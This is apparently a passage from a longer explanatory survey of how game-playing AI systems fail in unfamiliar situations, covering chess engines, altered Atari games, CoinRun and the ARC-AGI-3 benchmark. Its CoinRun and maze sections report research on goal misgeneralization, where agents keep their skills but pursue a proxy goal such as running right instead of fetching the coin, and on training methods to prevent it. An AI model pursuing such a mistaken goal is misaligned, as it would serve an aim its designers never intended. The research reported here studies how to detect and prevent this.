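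They measured playing strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57 per cent. Player 0 was about 30 points stronger than the ordinary AlphaZero, and the team was about 50 points stronger. The games began from 74 openings that a grandmaster had chosen to favour one side. The team's figure needs some care because they picked its player for each opening using results from other games in that opening. This is a reasonable way to use specialists when such results exist, but it would not help in an opening that nobody had tried.

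This was in 2023. Researchers have since tested other remedies, including giving the learner exact answers during training, and have looked more closely at what counts as an error.

### Errors that a weaker player can prove

Chess puzzles have known solutions, but in most positions nobody can tell whether a superhuman program's evaluation is right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) therefore compared a program's evaluations of pairs of positions that must have the same value. If the two evaluations differ widely, at least one is wrong, and even a beginner can verify this without knowing which.

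They used four such checks on Leela. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation. Making Leela's recommended move should not change it either, apart from a small drift as the game nears its end. Swapping White's and Black's set-ups, along with whose turn it is, should not change the evaluation for the player to move. If there are no pawns and castling is not possible, the rules are the same in every direction, so rotating or reflecting the position should not change the evaluation.

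For the first three checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from a database of games. Pawnless positions are rare in master play, so for the fourth check they generated 200,000 at random, giving both sides the same four pieces besides the king. Leela examined 400 positions for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 is about the gap between an even position and a very good one.

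| Check | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela is nearly always consistent, but some exceptions are drastic. In one position from a master game, it gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because the move lets White force checkmate.

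Differences above 0.5 occur after 3 in 10,000 recommended moves. If such errors were spread evenly and independently over games, a player who makes 40 moves per game would encounter one about every 80 games. Most would probably not lead to a loss, since an evaluation can be badly off while the chosen move is still good.

Large differences are most common on the pawnless boards, which are the least like Leela's training games. That fits the idea that programs do worst where they have practised least, but the comparison is not quite fair because Fluri and colleagues tried seven rotations and reflections of each pawnless board and kept the biggest difference, while the other checks compare a single pair. The program's design likely explains the low rate for swapped sides. In AlphaZero and programs that follow its design, the input always shows the board from the point of view of the player to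 move, so a position and its swapped twin give the network almost the same input. Nobody built in the symmetry of pawnless boards, and self-play did little to teach it to the network.

Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures deliberately, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly modifies the positions with the worst inconsistencies and keeps the most promising results. With Leela examining 1,600 positions per evaluation, this found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. It found fewer small ones, as expected of a method that selects for the worst cases.

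Stockfish also failed every type of check in some positions, with both its learned evaluation and its older hand-written one. Passing the checks doesn't prove that a program is correct, because a program that wrongly judged a fortress to be lost would still pass if it judged every rotated or swapped version to be lost too.

### Strong play and perfect play

An endgame tablebase is a database that lists whether each position with up to a certain number of pieces is won, lost or drawn with best play. Programmers build one by starting from positions where the game is over and working backwards. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses tablebases to identify human mistakes in large collections of games. Researchers can check an engine's moves the same way, but the tablebases that Stockfish used in AlphaZero's day covered only six pieces, and sometimes seven, while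 Penrose's position has 17. Some engines, including Leela, can also look up the answers during play, which makes their own evaluations of these endings less important.

In smaller games, a solver can judge every move from the start of the game. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used this in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* to distinguish strong play, which beats good opponents, from perfect play, which chooses a best move in every legal position. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on Chomp and on Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four.

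Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares in which the top-left square is poisoned. A move takes a square and everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned square loses. On a 2 by 2 board, the first player wins by taking the bottom-right square. Two safe squares remain, the opponent takes one, and the first player takes the other. On larger square boards, the first player can win the same way, by leaving two arms of equal length and copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm.

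The solver gives every position a Grundy number, the smallest non-negative whole number not given to any position reachable in one move. A position numbered 0 is lost for the player to move, so a player in a winning position should move to a position numbered 0.

In sample games of Chomp on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, the plain AlphaZero program made the right move every time it had a winning one. On boards one column wider, where the copying trick no longer works, it usually made a mistake on its first move. It played no perfect games in 60 on either of the wider boards, or in Connect Four. Kong and colleagues describe its play as strong in both games, which is too generous for Chomp on the larger board, where it chose a best move less than half the time.

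They then added a term to the training formula that penalises the network for giving a low probability to the solver's best moves. The search and the self-play stayed the same.

| Game | Best moves, plain AlphaZero | Best moves, with solver's help | Perfect games, with solver's help | Random positions, with solver's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 right |
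| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 right |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 right |

On the 10 by 11 board, the program played 60 perfect games out of 60 but chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 positions that the researchers had reached through random moves. Kong and colleagues suggest that its perfect games may have left it brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches. On the smaller board, however, it made mistakes in nearly half its games and none in the random positions. The 10 by 11 result shows that a program can have a perfect record from the usual start and still make errors elsewhere, but with so few positions tested and the opposite result on the smaller board, it does not show how common this is.

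The study also found that self-play can mislabel positions. In Connect Four, the plain program's games included 814 positions that were lost for the player to move, but in 117 of them that player went on to win because the opponent made a mistake. The program then trains on each of those positions as a win. If both sides misjudge a position in the same way, their games don't correct the error. Yet the program with the solver's help had slightly more of these cases, 150 out of 863, so bad labels can't fully explain the difference between the two programs.

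Kong and colleagues warn against generalising from two small games, but there are signs of similar trouble in chess. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) found chess positions where Leela had difficulty finding the winning move because it depended on parity, meaning whether some number of moves was odd or even. Parity is often hard for neural networks to learn because changing a single item reverses the answer.

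### Boards nobody trained on

All these programs met unfamiliar positions as a side effect of how they practised. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) deliberately tested a program on unfamiliar positions. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to imitate Stockfish's choices in over 500 million positions from online games. It doesn't search ahead, and nobody gave it the rules. It takes a text description of the board and outputs a move, which may be illegal.

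Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only through promotion. This gave them two kinds of unfamiliar board, one where a player has more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three white queens, and one where a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. The other two kinds come from chess variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them.

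The network still followed the rules very well in unusual positions. On ordinary test positions, every move it chose was legal. Its moves were legal 97.2 per cent of the time with extra pieces, 97.6 per cent with same-coloured bishops, 96.5 per cent in Chess960 starting positions, and 90.2 per cent on boards the researchers had made up with as many as 15 white knights. A system that had only memorised positions could not do this, so the network had apparently learned how a knight moves separately from how many knights there usually are.

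The mistakes also followed a pattern. In a set of puzzles with unfamiliar material, the network made only four illegal moves, and each time it moved a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields its own king. The puzzles included 342 positions with a pinned piece, so the network usually handled these correctly too.

The network also solved unfamiliar puzzles nearly as well as familiar ones, getting the whole sequence right 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent. In other positions with extra pieces, it chose Stockfish's top move about 30 per cent of the time, down from 56 per cent on ordinary test positions. Part of that drop may not be due to unfamiliarity, because a strong player can easily differ from Stockfish when several moves are about equally good, whereas puzzles have only one good move. The network failed more clearly on the boards full of knights,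 where its move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8 per cent of the time. A player choosing at random would do as well if there were about 70 legal moves.

Small error rates per move add up over a whole game. In tournament play, the network made legal moves 99.92 per cent of the time in standard chess, 99.36 per cent in Chess960 and 95.96 per cent in Horde. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 moves would be about 3 per cent in standard chess, 23 per cent in Chess960 and 81 per cent in Horde.

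Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. But on Lichess, a website where it played people and other programs, its ratings were about the same, 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that human opponents also depend on memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces harms their play as much as the network's. Stockfish searches for a good move in either game, and its play suffers much less.

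In Horde it came last, against a version of Stockfish adapted to the variant, and its Lichess rating was 1178. It still won 31 of 250 games as White. Mészáros and colleagues report 76 wins as Black, but this looks like the total for both colours, since their table of individual results allows at most 45 as Black. Even 45 is notable, because the network had no information about Black's new aim of capturing every White piece. Capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess, and the same habit helps Black in Horde.

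Even on familiar boards, the network can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw, because its input contains only the current position. Opponents on Lichess drew with it far more often than Stockfish did. AlphaZero's designers had closed this gap by hand, by including a count of repetitions in its input.

### Language models and swapped pieces

Language models learn about chess mostly from text, in which the pieces nearly always start on the same squares. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues asked models including GPT-4 whether short sequences of opening moves were legal. The models did much worse at the same task when told that the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, even though each piece still moved the same way.

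This result contrasts with the transformer's success at Chess960, but the tasks differ. The chess transformer receives the full position before every move, whereas Wu and colleagues' models had to set up the altered board and follow the moves themselves, so one lapse into the usual arrangement could make the answer wrong. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

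Mészáros and colleagues cite 2025 work on puzzles other than chess, in which Malek and colleagues found that leading language models of the time often failed on simplified versions of tasks they otherwise did well. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain these failures. Mészáros and colleagues think the models had memorised ways of solving the usual versions and could not adapt them.

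## Atari and CoinRun: video games changed after training

The program in Mitchell's Breakout example had learned to knock down a wall of bricks by hitting a ball with a paddle at the bottom of the screen. Its score collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, concluded that the program had learned no concept of a paddle or a wall.

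Researchers call such a program an agent. It receives the last few images from the screen and chooses an action, such as moving left. Nobody tells it what the images show. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more points than expected, and less likely if it led to fewer. Unlike AlphaZero, most of these agents have no copy of the rules and don't look ahead, so they act directly on the network's output.

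### Breakout with a raised paddle

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious trained agents on 200,000 frames of ordinary Breakout using A3C, a leading method of the time. They then tested the agents, with no further training, on versions with a different layout but the same physics. One version had a raised paddle, and another had a wall across the middle of the screen. In a third, the target jumped to a random place whenever the ball hit it. The last had no bricks, and the agent had to keep three balls in the air.

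"Schema Networks" introduces a system that learns small rules of cause and effect, and compares it with A3C. One rule might be that a ball moving down onto the paddle will move up next. The system chooses its actions by working backwards from a reward through these rules. The Schema Network trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version of Breakout.

| Version of Breakout | A3C, images only | A3C, images and object data | Schema Network |
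|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not reported | not reported | 36.33 |
| Raised paddle | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Jumping target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on ordinary Breakout, so their figures don't show how far its score fell. They also trained it on fewer frames than later Atari studies, which typically use 200 million. But they averaged only the best two of five training runs, which favours A3C. With the raised paddle, it averaged 0.60 points with a standard deviation of 20, so some games went much better than the average. Marcus's claim that it had no concept of a paddle is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, but whatever it had learned about the paddle depended heavily on the paddle's height.

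The middle column shows A3C's scores after Kansky and colleagues added layers to the image marking which pixels belonged to the ball, the bricks, the walls and each part of the paddle. This tested whether A3C had done badly because it could not pick out the paddle in its new place. The score with the raised paddle rose to 11.10, about a quarter of the Schema Network's, and the score with the wall did not improve. Evidently, knowing where the objects were was not enough for A3C to play well after these changes.

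In another test, bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost a point. The colours were mixed at random in training, but in the test all the bricks that earned points were on one side. The Schema Network aimed for that side when it could and averaged 5.77 points. A3C showed no preference for either side, averaging −3.80 points from images alone and 1.55 with object data.

The tests suited the Schema Network because its designers built it to learn the game's physics, then chose versions that kept the physics the same. The network also relied on a separate vision system to divide the screen into objects, and nothing in the games moved randomly. Kansky and colleagues wrote that humans have no trouble with such changes, but they did not test any people.

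### Making the games easier

If an agent does worse in an altered game, the new version may simply be harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, addressed this by mostly making the games easier. The code of the Atari games is proprietary, so their software, HackAtari, changes numbers in a game's memory while the game runs. It can recolour objects and stop or remove enemies, and it offers more than 220 variations.

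Their best example is Pong, in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth and a player scores when the other misses. The game moves the opponent's paddle up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can therefore do well by tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This is a shortcut, a cue that predicts success in training but is not what the task is about.

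Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was heading towards the agent. This should not bother a player who watches the ball, and it may even help, since the opponent can't get into position early. But an agent trained with DQN, the method that made Atari games a standard test, went from winning by 19 points on average to losing by 15. Anyone inspecting such an agent beforehand could easily have missed the problem, because importance maps, which show the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choices, had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

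The result shows that most of the agents depended on the opponent's paddle, but it leaves some doubt about exactly what went wrong. The agents never saw a motionless paddle with the ball approaching during training, so seeing one might disrupt a network in other ways than by removing a shortcut.

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that learn from screen images, most of them downloaded from public collections. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games and got no further training. Each played 30 games of every version, and the researchers averaged the middle half of the scores to limit the effect of extreme results. The table shows some scores before and after a change.

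| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
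| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. DQN's score fell to zero when the traffic was stopped, even though this should have made the game trivial. In a version that stops the cars at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39, better than in the original, but IMPALA's score fell to 11. It would have been hard to predict from the original scores which change would hurt which agent.

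The Breakout results show that the agents depend on how the paddle and ball look. This is not necessarily a shortcut like the one in Pong, because any player has to recognise the ball somehow. Blüml and colleagues' PPO agents received the screen in greyscale, while people saw it in colour, so the new colour reached the agents as a change in brightness and may have made the ball fainter.

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers subtracted the score of random play and calculated

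change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where *M* and *R* are the agent's score and the random score in the original game, and *M′* and *R′* are the same in the altered game. A change of −100 per cent means the agent did no better than random play. If random play loses Pong by about 21 points, the worst possible result, in both versions, DQN's change is (6 − 40)/40, or −85 per cent. IMPALA's is −10 per cent.

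This formula doesn't account for points that the change itself adds or removes. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey and scores by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. One variation removes the monkeys, so agents can no longer score by punching them. Some drop is therefore expected, but DQN's score fell from 9,669 to 19, and the scores of PPO and IMPALA fell to zero. The agents didn't reach the joey even with no enemies to avoid. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents in this game prioritize killing enemies over the rescue.

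### How people coped

To test the claim that the altered games are easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 participants online, aged 18 to 73 (the paper gives the number as 134 elsewhere). Each participant played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then spent 15 minutes on one variation.

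People's scores rose sharply in 11 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player but also awards more for each robbery. They fell noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired or had learned a safe route that no longer worked. The second explanation would be a milder form of the agents' problem. Every image-based agent they tested on Ms. Pac-Man lost a larger share of its score than people did.

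Several features of the study make the size of the contrast hard to interpret. The researchers chose these 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and the researchers expected that people would not. Participants always played the variation last, after more practice, and could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were fixed. People also already knew what roads and cars are. None of this explains why an agent would fail to cross a road after the traffic stopped, but the study does not separate what people learned from the original game from what they already knew or picked up afterwards.

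### Agents that lost less

IMPALA was the main exception among the agents that learn from images. Its average score across the variations stayed above the human level, which Blüml and colleagues based on professional testers playing the original games. But its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games in the human study. A few very large gains raised its average, such as an increase from 3,543 to 240,218 points in a variation of Asterix.

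Why IMPALA held up better is unclear. Blüml and colleagues credit its larger network in one place and its training method in another. They describe the PPO agents' network as the small standard one in the main text but as one like IMPALA's in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the network can't be the whole explanation, because PPO did much worse with a similar one.

Other agents received lists of objects and their properties, such as position and size, instead of raw images. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most changes to how a game played still caused large drops in their scores. Kansky and colleagues found something similar in Breakout, where object data helped A3C with the raised paddle but did not solve the problem. Of all the agents tested, SCoBots had the smallest overall drop. They choose actions with decision trees, which are chains of simple questions about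 the objects. Their normalised score fell by 20 per cent overall, and by less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games.

### More levels

The usual remedy is to vary the training, because an agent that has played with paddles at many heights can't rely on any one height. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how much variety an agent needs in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using CoinRun, a game they designed at OpenAI for the purpose. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like.

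The researchers trained some agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, from which each agent saw about 2 million. All the agents trained for the same total time. The researchers then tested them on new levels from the same generator. One group of agents used the three-layer network from the original DQN agent, and the other used the deeper network designed for IMPALA.

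| Training levels | Small network: training levels solved | Small network: new levels solved | Deeper network: training levels solved | Deeper network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

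An agent trained on 100 levels solves nearly all of them but fails a third of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between success rates on training levels and new levels shrinks from about 33 percentage points to 1.7 for the small network and 0.3 for the deeper one. The small network's gap shrank partly because it did worse on its training levels, perhaps because it could no longer memorise them. The deeper network got better at new levels while doing almost as well as before on its training levels.

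The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game, Cobbe and colleagues still found a difference of nearly 12 points between training mazes and new ones after training on 16,000 mazes, and closing that gap took 128,000. Other measures helped in CoinRun, including covering random patches of the image and making the agent take occasional random actions.

These results are encouraging for rare situations that resemble the training levels. The agent doesn't have to train on every level, because what it learns about jumping over one pit carries over to the next. But the same generator made the training and test levels, so the same features stayed fixed in both.

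### The coin at the end of the level

The coin was always at the right end of the level, so an agent that runs to the right and an agent that looks for the coin would get exactly the same score, however many such levels they play. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

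They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned rewards in training. They consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong aim can do more harm than an incompetent one. An agent's "goal" here means the aim that best fits its behaviour.

The score alone can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often the agent would do so if the coin were invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same failure, reports that in such a comparison a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

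Running to the right and running to the wall at the end also look the same in ordinary levels. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. Like AlphaZero, these agents have one output for choosing actions and another for estimating how well things will go. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to it. So the two outputs had learned different substitutes for the coin, the first moving right and the second getting close to the end wall.

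The team found the same kind of failure in mazes. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese moved. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. They had trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the game was changed to have twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for. Some spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which were the ones they already had.

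It is not always obvious what an agent should have learned. In one maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. When Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was a mistake depends on what its designers intended.

### How many levels need a moved coin

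When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, agents became far more likely to go for it. Moving it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents trained with the coin's position varied in every level, but only within the rightmost 20 per cent. These agents also found coins placed anywhere else. Agents needed more variety in the mazes. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

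Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of levels changed what most agents learned, which is surprising because the moved coins contribute so little to the total reward. If an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident in about 55 per cent of the altered levels, it misses the coin in the other 45 per cent and loses only about 0.9 per cent of the reward available across all levels. Langosco and colleagues did not test moving the coin in a smaller share of levels.

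*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the levels that reveal a wrong goal are rarer. Scores run from 0 to 1, and α is the share of training levels in which the wrong goal leads to a worse score than the right one. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Training is imperfect and stops within some margin ε of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore end with an agent that has the wrong goal, although the theorem doesn't show that it will.

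They tested this in three simple maze games similar to Langosco and colleagues', varying α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary random sampling of levels, agents in two of the games learned the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels were revealing. In the third game, 1 per cent was enough, and much longer training helped slightly. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

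### Choosing levels by regret

Instead of leaving the share of revealing levels to chance, a training program can look for them. The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested does not require anyone to know what the wrong goal is. It uses the agent's regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. For an agent π and a level θ,

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

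where *V* is the expected score and the maximum is over all possible agents π′. A low score alone would be a poor guide, because some levels are impossible. Nobody can score on those, so the regret is zero and the program doesn't waste time on them.

During training, an adversary, which is another part of the training program, picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce it. The method is called minimax regret because it aims to make the agent's worst-case regret as small as possible. An ideal agent would have no regret on any level. If training gets within ε of that ideal against the strongest possible adversary, the agent's regret is at most ε on any mixture of levels, including mixtures that were very rare in training. Under these ideal conditions, the agent can't have learned a goal that would raise its regret above ε.

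Real training programs can only approximate the adversary. One version, prioritized level replay, generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores those with the highest. The agent trains only on stored levels, and the program keeps updating their regret estimates. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 10 of 1,000 new mazes, and the agent always runs to the corner. Its regret is high in those 10 mazes and close to zero in the rest, so the program stores the 10 and the agent trains on them repeatedly. Once the agent has learned to go to the cheese, its regret on them falls and other levels replace them. Another version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels on which the agent's regret is high.

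Both versions usually picked revealing levels far more often than chance. In the game with cheese in the corner, random sampling needed about 10 per cent of levels to be revealing, while every regret-based method worked with 1 per cent, and some with less. ACCEL did best when it could calculate the highest possible score exactly. It then learned the right goal in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was revealing.

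For most tasks, however, nobody can calculate the best possible score, so the program uses the best score the agent has achieved on that level instead. If the agent has never done well there, the estimated regret is low and the program passes over the level, although it may be the kind the agent needs. This happened in the game with keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling.

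The adversary also needs a way to reach the revealing levels. When α was zero and ACCEL's edits could not change a level from one type to the other, it could not find any. When the edits could create revealing levels, it succeeded even with α at zero. A similar program could discover on its own that an agent can't handle a raised paddle, but only if someone had let the program change the paddle's height.

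Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. This is easy to ensure in a maze, where the cheese is worth one point wherever it is. In more complicated tasks, the designers have to decide what counts as success in situations they may never have considered. If they get it wrong, the adversary will make the agent practise the wrong behaviour.

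## ARC-AGI-3: general-purpose models in games they have never seen

The training programs in the last examples could vary only what somebody had allowed them to. A more ambitious idea is a program that needs no practice at a game because it can work out the rules while playing. ARC-AGI-3 tests this idea with a set of 135 short games. Most of the programs tested are general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, which developers train on a huge range of material rather than for any one game.

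The games come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet started with Mike Knoop in 2024. Chollet argued in 2019 that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, since a system can get very good at one task through practice alone. In his first two sets of puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. By July 2026 the best models were solving over 90 per cent of the puzzles in each set. The third set, released in March 2026, consists of games instead.

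### A game without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win, and how to submit a move. It has to find out for itself what the keys do and what counts as winning.

According to the foundation's paper on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely on what the paper calls core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as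 two separate programs.

A maze game code-named tu93 illustrates how the difficulty builds up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, played it in a special set-up that let it write and run code. Astra first wrote a small program to find its way through the maze. It then added one with rules for combat with the maze's guards and another that modelled the patrols moving through it. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened on the screen, which would reveal a wrong rule. Human testers and models in the official test can't run code, so they must do all this by reasoning and memory.

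The first level of each game is deliberately easy. In a game called ls20, pressing keys at random wins the first level about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the player has discovered so far, and random play should win them less than once in 10,000 attempts. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven each.

### Testing people

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. The 486 participants got no instructions and made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Half the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

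A game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. ARC Prize bases its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games on this rule, so the claim does not mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. The designers also reworked games that too few people could finish, so they built some of the human advantage into the selection, much as Blüml and colleagues did when they chose Atari variations that people were likely to handle well.

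### Scoring by actions

A preview of the benchmark in 2025 had shown why counting solved levels would not be enough. Its rules allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The winning entry was a small network that learned which actions changed the picture and then tried a great many of them. ARC Prize wanted a score that such a search could not push up, so it compares the number of actions with the number people needed:

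level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the human baseline, the median among the players who completed that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 per cent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number, where it could score at most 4 per cent.

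Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1/21 and the last 6/21. A model's score for a game can't exceed the total weight of the levels it completed, so a model that misses only the last of six levels gets at most 15/21, or about 71 per cent. The overall score is the average over all games.

The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, so on hard levels it reflects a few successful players. The original baseline was stricter because it used the second-best of ten players. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led under that rule with 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the April 2026 revision, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50 per cent, roughly what a model would score by finishing only the first level of each game in three times as many actions as people needed.

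### From half a per cent to nearly everything

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43 per cent and 0.18 per cent respectively, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 per cent. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's new model, which also finished five public games that no model had beaten before. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same kind of minimal test conditions and 99.9 per cent under different ones.

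The difference is in the harness, the software that passes observations to a model during a test, manages its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry notes to itself from turn to turn, but not the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the private reasoning between turns and, when the record of the game gets too long, replaces the record with a summary, a process called compaction.

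ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, so the differences within the right-hand column mean little. Reasoning effort makes a large but inconsistent difference in the Standard harness, where Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none.

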